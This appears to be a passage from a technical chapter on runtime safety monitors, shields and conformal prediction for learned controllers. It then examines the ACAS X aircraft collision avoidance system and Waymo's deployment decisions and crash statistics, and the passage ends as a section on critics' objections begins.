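Engineers can compute the recoverable set in advance or simulate the backup during operation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the choice as a trade-off between computing time and caution. Simple formulas run fast but may trigger the backup too early. Simulation handles a changing scene better, but its predictions become less reliable further into the future. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), a car computes its reachable set as it drives and switches to the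 backup if that set touches an obstacle or another car's reachable set. The calculation assumes that the other car keeps its speed and direction for a short time, so a sudden swerve could invalidate it.

The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the policy. If it returns control as soon as the car is back inside the safe set, the policy may immediately steer out again, and the two controllers will alternate rapidly. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore requires a minimum time under the backup controller. Without one, switching can make the vehicle unstable even if each controller is stable by itself.

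### A flight test on an F-16

Another way to avoid abrupt switching is to mix the two commands. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested this on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. Their system, Guardrails, computes

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have if it began its backup manoeuvre now, and β sets how sharply the system intervenes. Far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally, while at h = 0 the backup has full control. The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn, which takes the aircraft away from a boundary.

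Guardrails completed 14 test points over five flights in September 2024. The limits were an altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, a load between 0.2 and 4 g, and a geofence, a boundary the aircraft must not cross. The pilot tried to break these limits, in one test repeatedly for ten minutes, but the aircraft never crossed the altitude limits or the geofence.

The aircraft exceeded the load limit by fractions of a g because Guardrails limited only the commanded load and used a simplified model of the aircraft's response. The aircraft also bobbed while the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and Guardrails intervened earlier than necessary near the floor. A stronger intervention would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot less control.

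Even if the 14 test points were independent runs from ordinary operation, 14 successes would only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 19%. The flights are better evidence that the method works on a real aircraft under deliberate attack. They involved a human pilot, so they do not show how the system would handle a learned policy's commands.

### Shields

A shield does a similar job for a policy that chooses from a list of actions. In an MDP, engineers first compute the winning region, the set of states from which some policy can avoid every bad state forever. In each state, the shield then removes any action that could lead out of this region, and the policy chooses among the rest.

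When the state is only partly observed, the shield has to work from the belief. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) use only the belief's support, meaning the set of states with a probability above zero. That is enough because their shield allows no risk, so the exact probability of a possible bad state does not matter. Engineers therefore need to know which transitions and observations can occur, but not how often. If the model leaves out one that can occur, the guarantee no longer holds.

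At the crosswalk, this strictness keeps the car stopped however many readings detect no one, because the sensor can miss a pedestrian and "present" therefore stays in the support. To drive on, the car would need an observation that is impossible with a pedestrian there, for example by creeping forward until it can see behind the truck. A shield that accepted a small risk could let the car go, but it would need the probabilities and would depend on the sensor model again.

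A shield that only forbids bad states can also leave a robot with no allowed action. Carr and colleagues avoid this by requiring that the robot can still reach its goal. The number of possible supports is another obstacle, since a robot that might be in any of 20 identical-looking cells has about a million. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) combines smaller shields, each of which limits the size of the support, to keep the computation manageable.

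Carr and colleagues also found that giving a learning agent the support without the shield did not make it safe, and that even trained agents sometimes acted unsafely without a shield. In their experiments, agents that had learned with a shield stayed safe after the researchers gradually removed it. This is encouraging, but removing the shield also removes the safety guarantee, so a team that plans to deploy the policy without a shield has to test it that way.

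### Conformal prediction

A monitor often has to predict what people will do. Conformal prediction uses the past errors of any forecasting method to build a region that contains the true outcome with a stated probability.

Suppose a car predicts the path of each pedestrian. Engineers record 99 encounters that they did not use to build the predictor, and for each one they note the largest distance between the predicted and the actual position. They sort these errors and, for 95% coverage, take the one with rank

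(99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95

If the 95th smallest error is 1.2 metres, the next pedestrian has at least a 95% chance of staying within 1.2 metres of the predicted path. The monitor adds 1.2 metres to the separation it requires.

If the new encounter is just like the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 95th smallest of the old errors only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a 5% probability. This holds even if the predictor is poor, but the region will be larger.

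The 95% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. For a set of 99 errors, the true coverage typically differs from 95% by about 2 percentage points. Coverage of 99.99% requires at least 9,999 records. Conformal prediction is therefore better suited to setting everyday margins than to supporting claims about very rare accidents.

The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that the old and new encounters would be equally likely in any order. The policy's actions can break this condition. If engineers calibrate with a slow car and then let it drive faster because the region turned out small, pedestrians will react differently and the old errors will no longer apply.

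Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, repair this by adding a margin at each policy update. They start with a region large enough to be safe, drive, collect new errors and compute

new radius = calibrated radius + β × largest change in the car's commands

where β limits how far a pedestrian's path can shift in response. If β is 0.5 metres for each 1 m/s of change and the new plan changes the speed by up to 0.4 m/s, the radius grows by 0.2 metres.

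In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, recalibrating with the extra margin kept coverage at the 90% target while the radius shrank to about 0.78. With a single calibration at the start, the radius was about 0.54 and coverage fell to nearly zero. Recalibrating without the extra margin also brought coverage close to zero in the early updates, though it later recovered. The simulated pedestrian left the region by moving away from the car, so these coverage failures were not necessarily collisions.

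The weak point is β, because nobody knows exactly how strongly real pedestrians react, and an estimate from data can be too low. In 2026, *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* extended the approach to controllers based on barrier functions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also addresses shifts that policy changes cause, and assumes that engineers already have one safe policy to start from. *When Environments Shift* (2026) addresses external changes, such as denser traffic or poorer visibility.

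### How monitors and fallbacks fail

False alarms are common even with an accurate monitor, because danger is rare. If one moment in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 99% of dangers and gives a false alarm in 1% of safe moments, about ten in eleven interventions are unnecessary.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) recommends measuring a monitor's safety benefit, the hazard that remains and the availability lost by using it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies these measures to monitors for a vision system that helps aircraft land. Combining a monitor for operating conditions with one for unfamiliar images reduced the hazard score from 0.202 to 0.127, but also reduced availability by 0.275. The image monitor often rejected foggy or noisy images that the vision system could have handled.

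People may switch off a system that interrupts them too often. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, rolls the wings level and pulls up when it predicts a crash. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out at nearly 9 g and was diving towards the Arizona desert. During the system's development, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. To find an acceptable moment to intervene, researchers had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The researchers concluded that an intervention is not a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

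Waiting that long leaves little room for error, so a monitor can also switch too late. The monitor in the braking example switches at 16.8 metres. If a wet road cuts braking to 4.5 m/s², the car may need 18.0 metres to stop and cross the line by more than a metre, even though the monitor worked as designed.

The fallback itself can be dangerous. Stopping is a good fallback on a quiet street, but on a motorway it leaves a stationary car in fast traffic. A driver coming up behind at 30 m/s, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², needs 120 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stopped car until 100 metres away, the two cars will collide. Hobbs and colleagues use the term innocuity for the requirement that an intervention must not cause a different kind of harm. Auto GCAS, for example, must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling. A car could pull onto the hard shoulder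 instead of stopping in its lane, but it would have to find a gap and change lanes. That makes the fallback much harder to verify, and removes the simplicity that was the reason to trust it.

A monitor that shares a sensor with the policy can miss the same danger. If the truck at the crosswalk blocks both readings, a car following the look-twice plan hits a pedestrian in 2% of approaches. A monitor using the same sensor would leave that rate unchanged, because the truck blocks its view too. A second sensor with a clear view and an independent 80% detection rate would reduce the rate to 0.4%, provided the car can still stop.

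Shared computers pose a similar risk. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and that its guarantee holds only if the monitor and backup run correctly. Bad data can also make the fallback itself dangerous. If the navigation unit is faulty, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so it must not activate when a system it depends on has failed.

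### Testing the combined system

Hobbs and colleagues say that engineers need not verify the monitor again when the policy changes. That is true if the proof covers every command any policy could give. If the evidence is a detection rate, engineers do need to verify the monitor again, because the rate depends on which dangers the policy causes. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, 2022) found in simulated driving that further training could make the controller safer but the whole vehicle less safe.

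Suppose an old policy gets into danger 100 times in a million kilometres and the monitor prevents an accident in 95 of those cases, leaving 5 accidents. A new policy gets into danger only 20 times over the same distance, but these cases are unusual and the monitor prevents an accident in only 12 of them, leaving 8. Tests of the policy alone would show a fivefold reduction in dangerous situations, even though accidents would rise by 60%.

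The system under test should therefore be the policy, monitor and fallback together, and the team should repeat the main tests after every update. Several tests matter only for the combination:

- Start runs just before the monitor switches, at the speeds and angles the policy really produces, and check that the fallback succeeds from there.
- Make sensors fail, freeze or report late, including any that the policy and monitor share.
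- Bring the vehicle close to two limits at once. Separate fallbacks may conflict, for example if a climb to avoid the ground carries an aircraft across a geofence.
- Let the policy take control back, and look for rapid switching.
- Run the same scenarios without the monitor, to count the accidents it prevents and those it causes.

The tests should also include mistakes that the monitor has no rule against. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) injected random faults into the high-level commands of a simulated car. Monitoring the car's immediate safety was not enough to keep it on its mission, so the framework also checks whether each command is admissible for the mission.

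The first real trials need a separate fallback because the monitor is still unproven. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a hypothetical flight test of a neural network that flies an aircraft in formation with another. A safety pilot flies the aircraft to the test range and can take over at any time. A test engineer turns on the network and its monitor only for the test points, and a control room can end the test.

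## A finished case: aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS X, the aircraft collision avoidance system in several earlier examples, is a policy that engineers computed from a Markov decision process. Regulators then accepted it as an international standard, but airlines have not yet put it into service. The public record covers the model, the simulations, the failures and the flight tests.

Collision avoidance is the last layer of protection in the air. Airspace design and air traffic control keep most aircraft apart. If both fail, the avoidance system acts in roughly the final minute before a collision. It issues traffic advisories, which tell pilots to look for another aircraft, and resolution advisories, which tell them how to avoid it, for example by climbing at 1,500 feet per minute or more.

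### The hand-written rules of TCAS

The system that ACAS X is meant to replace is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS. The US Congress made it compulsory for airliners in 1987, after fatal collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. In simplified form, as Katz and colleagues describe it, TCAS follows these steps:

1. Extend the paths of both aircraft in a straight line at constant speed.
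2. Issue an advisory if the time to the closest approach and the predicted miss distance are below set thresholds.
3. Predict the result of a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds, and pick the direction that gives more vertical separation.
4. Among the advisories in that direction, pick the weakest that gives the required separation, for example 400 feet.

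Many more rules determine when to strengthen, weaken or reverse an advisory. An earlier simulation study estimated that the system cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both do and their pilots respond.

The weakness of TCAS is that each prediction assumes a single future. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots of one followed a controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory. As traffic grew denser, TCAS also produced more unnecessary alerts. Engineers struggled to fix this because changing one rule could unpredictably affect both the collision risk and the alert rate.

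### From rules to a table of costs

With ACAS X, the designers specify a model and a set of costs, and a computer works out when to alert. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, gives only vertical advisories. Its state has five variables:

- the difference in altitude between the two aircraft
- the vertical speed of the system's own aircraft
- the vertical speed of the other aircraft
- the previous advisory
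- the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation

The last variable stands for all the horizontal motion, which a climb or descent does not affect, and using one variable for it keeps the table small enough to compute. In the transition model, the other aircraft accelerates at random and the pilot responds after a random delay. A collision has a large penalty, and issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory has a smaller one.

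The solver uses dynamic programming. It starts when time has run out and the costs are known, then works backwards one step at a time. In a small example with invented numbers, altitude differences come in steps of 100 feet, and being level when time runs out has a cost of 1000. At each step, the difference rises by 100 feet with probability 0.25, falls by 100 feet with probability 0.25 and otherwise stays the same. An advisory to climb or descend adds another 100 feet in that direction and costs 20 per step.

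If the aircraft are level with one step left, they stay level with probability 0.5, so giving no advisory has an expected cost of 500. After a climb advisory, they stay level only if the random change cancels the climb, so the expected cost is 0.25 × 1000 + 20 = 270. The solver then uses the lowest cost in each state to calculate the costs one step earlier:

| Steps left | Aircraft level | Own aircraft 100 feet above | Own aircraft 200 feet above |
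|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Climb, 270 | Climb, 20 | No advisory, 0 |
| 2 | Climb, 97.5 | Climb, 25 | No advisory, 5 |
| 3 | Climb, 58.1 | Climb, 28.8 | No advisory, 8.8 |
| 4 | No advisory, 43.4 | No advisory, 31.1 | No advisory, 11.9 |

When the aircraft are level, climbing and descending are equally good options. With four steps left, waiting is better than either, because the aircraft may drift apart on their own and there is still time to act. Katz and colleagues show a similar region in a simplified ACAS X policy, where the system waits until it is clearer which aircraft will end up higher. The policy also gives no advisory just before some collisions, when neither a climb nor a descent would help, and a tester could easily mistake this for a fault.

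The real table stores a cost for every action in every state, and in flight the QMDP method averages these costs over the belief from the tracker. Suppose there are two steps left and the own aircraft is 200 feet above the other with probability 0.7 and 100 feet above with probability 0.3. From 100 feet, giving no advisory would cost 77.5. The averages are

no advisory: 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 77.5 = 26.8

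climb: 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 25 = 21.5

The system therefore advises a climb, even though giving no advisory would be best at the most likely altitude. TCAS uses a single estimate of the state and needs separate rules for uncertainty, such as one that withholds a resolution advisory when the other aircraft's track is very uncertain.

ACAS X handles some requirements by adding penalties to certain advisories during flight, for instance to discourage descents near the ground. It coordinates two equipped aircraft the same way. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses its advisory first and sends a message such as "do not climb", and the other then adds a large penalty to every climb advisory.

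### Encounter models and the measure of failure

To test the system, engineers needed an encounter model, a disturbance model of how aircraft move when they are close together. Researchers extracted encounters from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They fitted two Bayesian networks, graphs that record how variables depend on one another. The first network generates the starting conditions and preserves relationships such as the tendency of aircraft at higher altitudes to fly faster. The second generates the changes from each moment to the next. Sampling from both produces a complete encounter.

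Controllers' instructions often link the movements of two aircraft, so models of controlled traffic generate both paths together. Models of aircraft that fly by sight without such instructions generate each path separately. New types of aircraft may have too few records for either approach, in which case researchers have to rely on expert judgement.

The usual measure of failure is the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. With this definition, a simulator can treat each aircraft as a point. Fewer than one in ten near mid-air collisions is thought to be an actual collision. A system that cuts the probability of a near mid-air collision by a factor of 8 has a risk ratio of 0.125.

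### Simulation results

Lee and colleagues report results from MIT Lincoln Laboratory that compare ACAS Xa with the latest version of TCAS:

| Measure | Simulated encounters | TCAS | ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near collisions per 10,000, largest set | 75.2 million | 4.361 | 3.627 | 17% |
| Near collisions per 10,000, US radar model | 6.0 million | 2.179 | 1.744 | 20% |
| Near collisions per 10,000, smallest set | 100,000 | 410.6 | 187.3 | 54% |
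| Alerts, counted by aircraft | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Reversed advisories | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

In the largest set, the difference is about 5,500 near collisions, far more than chance could explain. But the improvement ranges from 17% to 54% depending on the set, so the choice of encounters affects the result much more than sampling error does. The rates are per simulated encounter, and most flights have no such encounter.

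The lower alert rate may matter as much for safety as the better advisories. In 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said that only 65% of pilots comply with TCAS advisories to climb and 70% with advisories to descend, according to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet. Suppose an advisory cuts the risk by a factor of 8 if the pilot follows it and has no effect otherwise. With 65% compliance, the risk ratio is

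0.65 × 0.125 + 0.35 = 0.43

With 75% compliance it would be 0.34, a 20% reduction, about what ACAS Xa achieved over TCAS in the two larger sets. The Air Current reports that studies have found pilots are more likely to respond when there are fewer unnecessary alerts.

### What the stress tests found

Lee and colleagues, who were on the team that validated ACAS X, ran adaptive stress testing on prototypes. In their simulations, the sensors had no noise and the pilots always complied, five seconds after the first advisory and three seconds after any change to it. The tests therefore concentrated on failures caused by the aircraft's movements, and could not reveal problems caused by noisy tracking or by pilots who ignore advisories.

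The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. In some, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. In others, an aircraft turned unusually fast, or a pilot manoeuvred against the advisory before complying. In still others, an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated towards the other just before they passed.

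The team judged many of these cases very unlikely in operation. It thought the sudden manoeuvres were even rarer than the encounter model implied, because the simulator left out the effect of traffic advisories, which warn pilots in advance. Alerting earlier could prevent some of these near collisions but would also produce more unnecessary alerts. These judgements are reasonable, but they rest on expert opinion about how pilots fly, so they are weaker evidence than a measured rate.

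With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters, and some exposed a flaw in coordination. Each pair of aircraft agrees separately on which will climb and which will descend. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from the other two normally stays level while they go around it. In rare cases, all three receive conflicting messages and must follow the same vertical rate, so they close in on each other without gaining vertical separation.

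The TCAS and ACAS X teams already knew about this flaw and were working on it. Finding it again still showed that the search could detect a real fault. The simulator also assigned one of these runs a probability density several billion times that of another three-aircraft failure, in which one aircraft was trapped between two others.

A differential search then looked for encounters that only one of the systems failed to resolve. From 2,700 starting encounters, it kept the ten highest-scoring paths for each:

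| Result | Paths | Starting encounters they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Only ACAS X has a near collision | 28 | 10 |
| Only TCAS has a near collision | 39 | 22 |

Paths from the same start are likely to resemble each other, so the last column is a better guide to the variety of failures.

Lee and colleagues concluded that all 28 ACAS X failures were rare in operation. Many involved an aircraft that turned while climbing or descending very fast, in one case at more than 4,800 feet per minute. TCAS resolved some of these encounters because it alerted earlier. ACAS X waits longer to avoid unnecessary alerts, which sometimes leaves too little time. TCAS had trouble when it reversed an advisory while the aircraft were crossing in altitude. In one example, the pilots' delayed responses made the aircraft cross three times before they came too close.

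### Tuning and flight tests

The designers could not know in advance which penalties would give an acceptable balance between collisions and alerts. They spent 15 months simulating the system, adjusting its logic by hand or with an optimiser, and simulating it again. This process is slow because each change requires new validation runs. The system may also become too closely adapted to the encounters used for tuning, so results from several encounter sets and from real flights are valuable.

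During development, the team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests. It used the data to check and update its simulators, collected pilots' opinions of the alerts, and found several performance problems to fix. The tests were not meant to measure the near-collision rate. Even if the encounters had been random and none had led to a near collision, they would only have shown that the rate was below about 1.1%, some 30 times the rate in the largest simulation.

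The system then underwent an operational evaluation, flying across the United States for nine months in unscripted traffic. The evaluation showed that the traffic advisory logic needed changes and the tracking algorithms needed further adjustment. Testing the resolution advisory table alone would probably have missed both problems.

### Standards, certification and monitoring

RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe develop the technical standards for avionics. Their committees include regulators, manufacturers, airlines, and pilots' and controllers' unions. The ACAS X standard includes the logic as computer code. Manufacturers load a ready-made table instead of translating hundreds of rules into software, so they all implement the same policy.

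RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018. The FAA's order for manufacturers took effect in February 2020, and ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* added the system to international standards from November 2022. A manufacturer still has to show that its equipment complies and obtain approval to install it on each type of aircraft.

The FAA classes a missing or incorrect resolution advisory as "hazardous", the category just below catastrophic, and a false one as "major". *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023) explains that the FAA accepts a higher probability of failure than is usual for the hazardous category because air traffic control and the pilots' own lookout also prevent collisions. The argument for the system therefore depends on these other protections, and would be weaker for an aircraft with no pilot on board.

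Approval also covers procedures. Pilots must give a resolution advisory priority over a controller's instruction, and controllers must stop giving separation instructions once they know a pilot is responding to an advisory.

Monitoring continues after deployment. TCAS and ACAS X automatically broadcast every resolution advisory, and regulators and researchers combine these messages with surveillance data to look for problems. This monitoring showed where TCAS alerts clashed with normal traffic patterns, and the ACAS X developers used the findings to reduce unwanted alerts.

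### Deployment by late 2026

The approval of ACAS Xa has not yet led to its use. In September 2023, Maggard reported that no manufacturer had applied for certification under the FAA's ACAS Xa order. By March 2026, the FAA had not certified a commercial version, according to The Air Current. European rules also permit ACAS Xa, but AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) reported in June that no systems were in service there.

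The FAA stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II equipment in 2022, but airlines can keep using what they have. A product manager at ACSS, which makes both kinds of system, told AIN that only completely new aircraft types will have to carry ACAS Xa, and expects it to be introduced between 2035 and 2040. The helicopter version, ACAS Xr, is at an earlier stage; its standard still had no document number in a June 2026 list from RTCA (2026), and ACSS plans to certify equipment around 2029. The safety gains of ACAS X over TCAS therefore remain simulation results that no airline service record has confirmed.

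Neither system gives resolution advisories below 1,000 feet. This limit drew attention in January 2025, when an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington about 300 feet above the ground, killing 67 people. Because of the limit, the jet's TCAS gave only a traffic advisory, about 19 seconds before impact. The helicopter had no collision avoidance system.

ACAS Xa has the same altitude limit, partly so that crews can move between the two systems easily. It would not have issued a resolution advisory at that height, regardless of how good its table is. TCAS had worked as specified, so the fault was in the specification, which excluded the airspace near airports where the risk of collision is highest. The US National Transportation Safety Board has recommended studying a lower limit for ACAS Xa, requiring ACAS X on aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and requiring ACAS Xr on helicopters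 in the busiest airspace once the standard exists.

*Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* (Daleo, 2026) reports that congressional negotiators agreed in December 2026 on a bill that would require many more aircraft to have ADS-B In by the end of 2031. ACAS X needs this equipment, which receives other aircraft's position broadcasts, so the bill could remove one obstacle to adopting ACAS X.

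### Why the method worked here

The most important advantage was probably the small number of state variables. With only five, a computer can calculate the best action for every state in a discretised model. Engineers cannot reduce the movements of cyclists, pedestrians and other cars around a car in a city to a single countdown. Transponders also report each aircraft's identity and altitude, so ACAS Xa does not have to recognise aircraft in camera images. Gliders and ultralights may carry no transponder, so a system that has to avoid them needs radar or cameras, whose errors are harder to model.

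The data were also unusually good. Radar had already recorded how aircraft behave over much of a continent, and TCAS provided a baseline and decades of experience with alerts. The developers of a new household robot have no comparable record of the situations it will meet.

The task is also narrow. The system chooses from a short list of advisories for about a minute, a trained pilot carries them out, and two distances define a near collision. A delivery robot or driverless car must act constantly and has many more ways to cause harm. Even with these advantages, ACAS X took most of a decade to go from initial FAA support to an accepted standard, and the manufacturer forecasts that it will take at least 17 more years to reach airliners.

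## Deciding to deploy road vehicles, and what happened next

ACAS X became an international standard before any airline used it. By contrast, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven hundreds of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel before the first global rules for driverless cars could take effect. Waymo's decision to deploy has therefore rested mainly on its own review of its evidence, and in California also on permits from state agencies.

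### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose a team changes the crosswalk car so that it takes three readings and drives on only if all three are silent. One claim in its safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On the streets where it operates, the car hits a hidden pedestrian in at most 0.1% of approaches |
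| Argument | A collision requires a pedestrian and three missed detections, so the rate is 0.1 × 0.2³ = 0.08% |
| Evidence | Street records with a pedestrian in 10% of approaches, sensor tests with a miss rate of 20%, and a million simulated approaches with a collision rate of 0.08% |
| Assumptions | The three readings miss independently, and the recorded streets resemble the ones in use |

The claim can be false even if all the evidence is correct. A parked truck can block every reading, so the readings are not independent, and the collision rate then stays at 2%, twenty times the limit. Once the team has written down its assumption that the readings are independent, a reviewer can ask for a test of it, such as the trials with a dummy behind a parked truck.

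*Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2026) proposes that reviewers work from the bottom up, judging every piece of evidence and then the support for each claim, both individually and in aggregate. In the crosswalk case, each piece of evidence would pass, and a reviewer would notice the gap only by asking whether all the evidence together supports the claim.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is one of two standards that shape how companies write safety cases. It covers the safety case as a whole, listing topics the case must address and calling for an independent assessment. It sets no pass mark for driving performance and no acceptable crash rate, so a developer that follows it must still justify its own threshold.

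ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. A truck that hides a pedestrian at a crosswalk is such a hazard, because the sensor works as designed and still can't detect the pedestrian. Under the standard, developers should set acceptance criteria, test the dangerous scenarios they know about, and search for the ones they don't. The search has no natural end, so developers also need to justify when they stop.

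### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The forum approved two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and Global Technical Regulation 26 is for parties to a 1998 agreement, including the United States.

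Both rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The main demands are:

- **Audits.** The manufacturer must run a safety management system and submit a safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a government approval authority reviews the case under Regulation 185, and a designated assessor may do so under the global regulation.
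- **Simulation.** The manufacturer has to show that its simulation tools are credible and that it understands their limits. Authorities can ask for demonstrations or further tests if they are not convinced, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft.
- **Track and road tests.** Assessors judge the coverage of simulated, track and road tests together, so one kind of test can fill a gap in another.
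- **Monitoring.** The manufacturer must keep monitoring the cars after deployment and report on their safety.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes several paragraphs of Regulation 185. The manufacturer has to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", and its tests must include conditions at and beyond the boundaries of the operational design domain (ODD). The quoted paragraphs require scenario coverage, and road tests count towards it. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes further than these paragraphs in concluding that miles driven are not evidence.

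This approach suits a technology for which nobody can list the dangerous situations in advance, but it makes the result depend heavily on the assessor. Two authorities could read the same safety case and disagree about whether its coverage is reasonable. GlobalAutoRegs lists a guidance document from November 2026 meant to make such judgements more consistent. It also lists a Japanese proposal to consider whether end-to-end networks need separate requirements, because investigators find it hard to reproduce the networks' behaviour or trace the cause of an accident.

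Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027. The global regulation does not take effect automatically. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country is expected to start its own process to adopt all or part of it, and must give reasons if it decides it can't. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027. The possible chapters include work zones and interactions with emergency responders, and Waymo had trouble with both in 2026.

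### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo has published more about its release decisions than most developers. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe twelve criteria that the company applies to each new combination of software, vehicle and service area:

| Criterion | What reviewers look at |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and whether engineers have reduced the serious ones |
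| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed a measurable test |
| Collision avoidance | Simulated conflicts that other road users start, scored against a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, against an adjusted human rate |
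| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and needless slowing |
| Road rules | Scores in set scenarios, and predicted violation rates against targets |
| Vulnerable road users | All notable events with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Coverage of scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Every reported bug, rated by its worst plausible outcome |
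| Risk management | Risks from missing or weak requirements, with deadlines for resolving them |
| Field safety | Problems in service, with the power to suspend all or part of it |

The reference driver in the collision avoidance tests is a model of an unimpaired person who is watching the conflict, which is a stricter benchmark than the average driver.

A decision then goes through these steps:

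1. Before the evaluation, the specialist who owns each criterion recommends a target, a committee of senior leaders reviews it, and a safety board approves it.
2. Each specialist writes a report on how the release performed.
3. The committee weighs the twelve reports and drafts a recommendation.
4. The board decides whether to release, and under what limits.
5. After the launch, other teams check whether the cars perform as predicted.

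The limits in the fourth step are an important part of the decision. The board can exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog, release the software to a few cars at first, cap total mileage, and divide that mileage among cities according to how well the company understands each one.

Setting targets before seeing the results is good practice, just as a tester should fix the specification before testing, but Favarò and colleagues publish none of the targets. They argue that industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use. Until the targets are published, nobody outside the company can tell whether a release passed comfortably or narrowly.

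The committee also combines the criteria by judgement rather than by formula. Favarò and colleagues think it is currently impossible to add up all the risks numerically. They say that a single failing indicator seldom makes the overall risk unreasonable, although single events have blocked releases in the past. Using judgement is sensible when the measures are noisy, but a strong result on crashes could then outweigh a weak result on one traffic rule. There is no public information on whether this has ever happened.

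### The crash record

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes the crash statistics as a check on the predictions made before release. Waymo's latest figures cover over 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Compared with human drivers, the cars were in 82% fewer crashes with any injury (841 fewer) and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The previous update (Waymo, 2026) also reported 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off. The comparison counts every crash that involved a Waymo car, whoever was at fault.

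By these figures, human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes over the same distance, compared with about 185 for Waymo. If the only uncertainty is chance variation in Waymo's count, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 79% to 84%. Errors in the human benchmark could matter more. For example, many minor crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police, so analysts have to estimate how many are missing. Even if the benchmark were twice the true rate, Waymo would still have 64% fewer injury crashes. The difference would disappear only if the benchmark were more than five times the true rate.

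The figure for serious injuries is less certain because it depends on far fewer crashes. If human drivers would have had 60 such crashes and Waymo had 3, for example, the reduction would be 95%, with an interval of 85% to 99%. The reported reduction was 92% at 170 million miles, 94% at 220 million and 95% at 270 million, but changes this small could easily be due to chance.

The distance driven so far is only just becoming long enough to be informative about deaths alone. It is about 275 million miles, which is how far Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than the US average. The miles driven so far also come from many software versions, and the newest has driven only a fraction of them.

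Critics have raised several objections:

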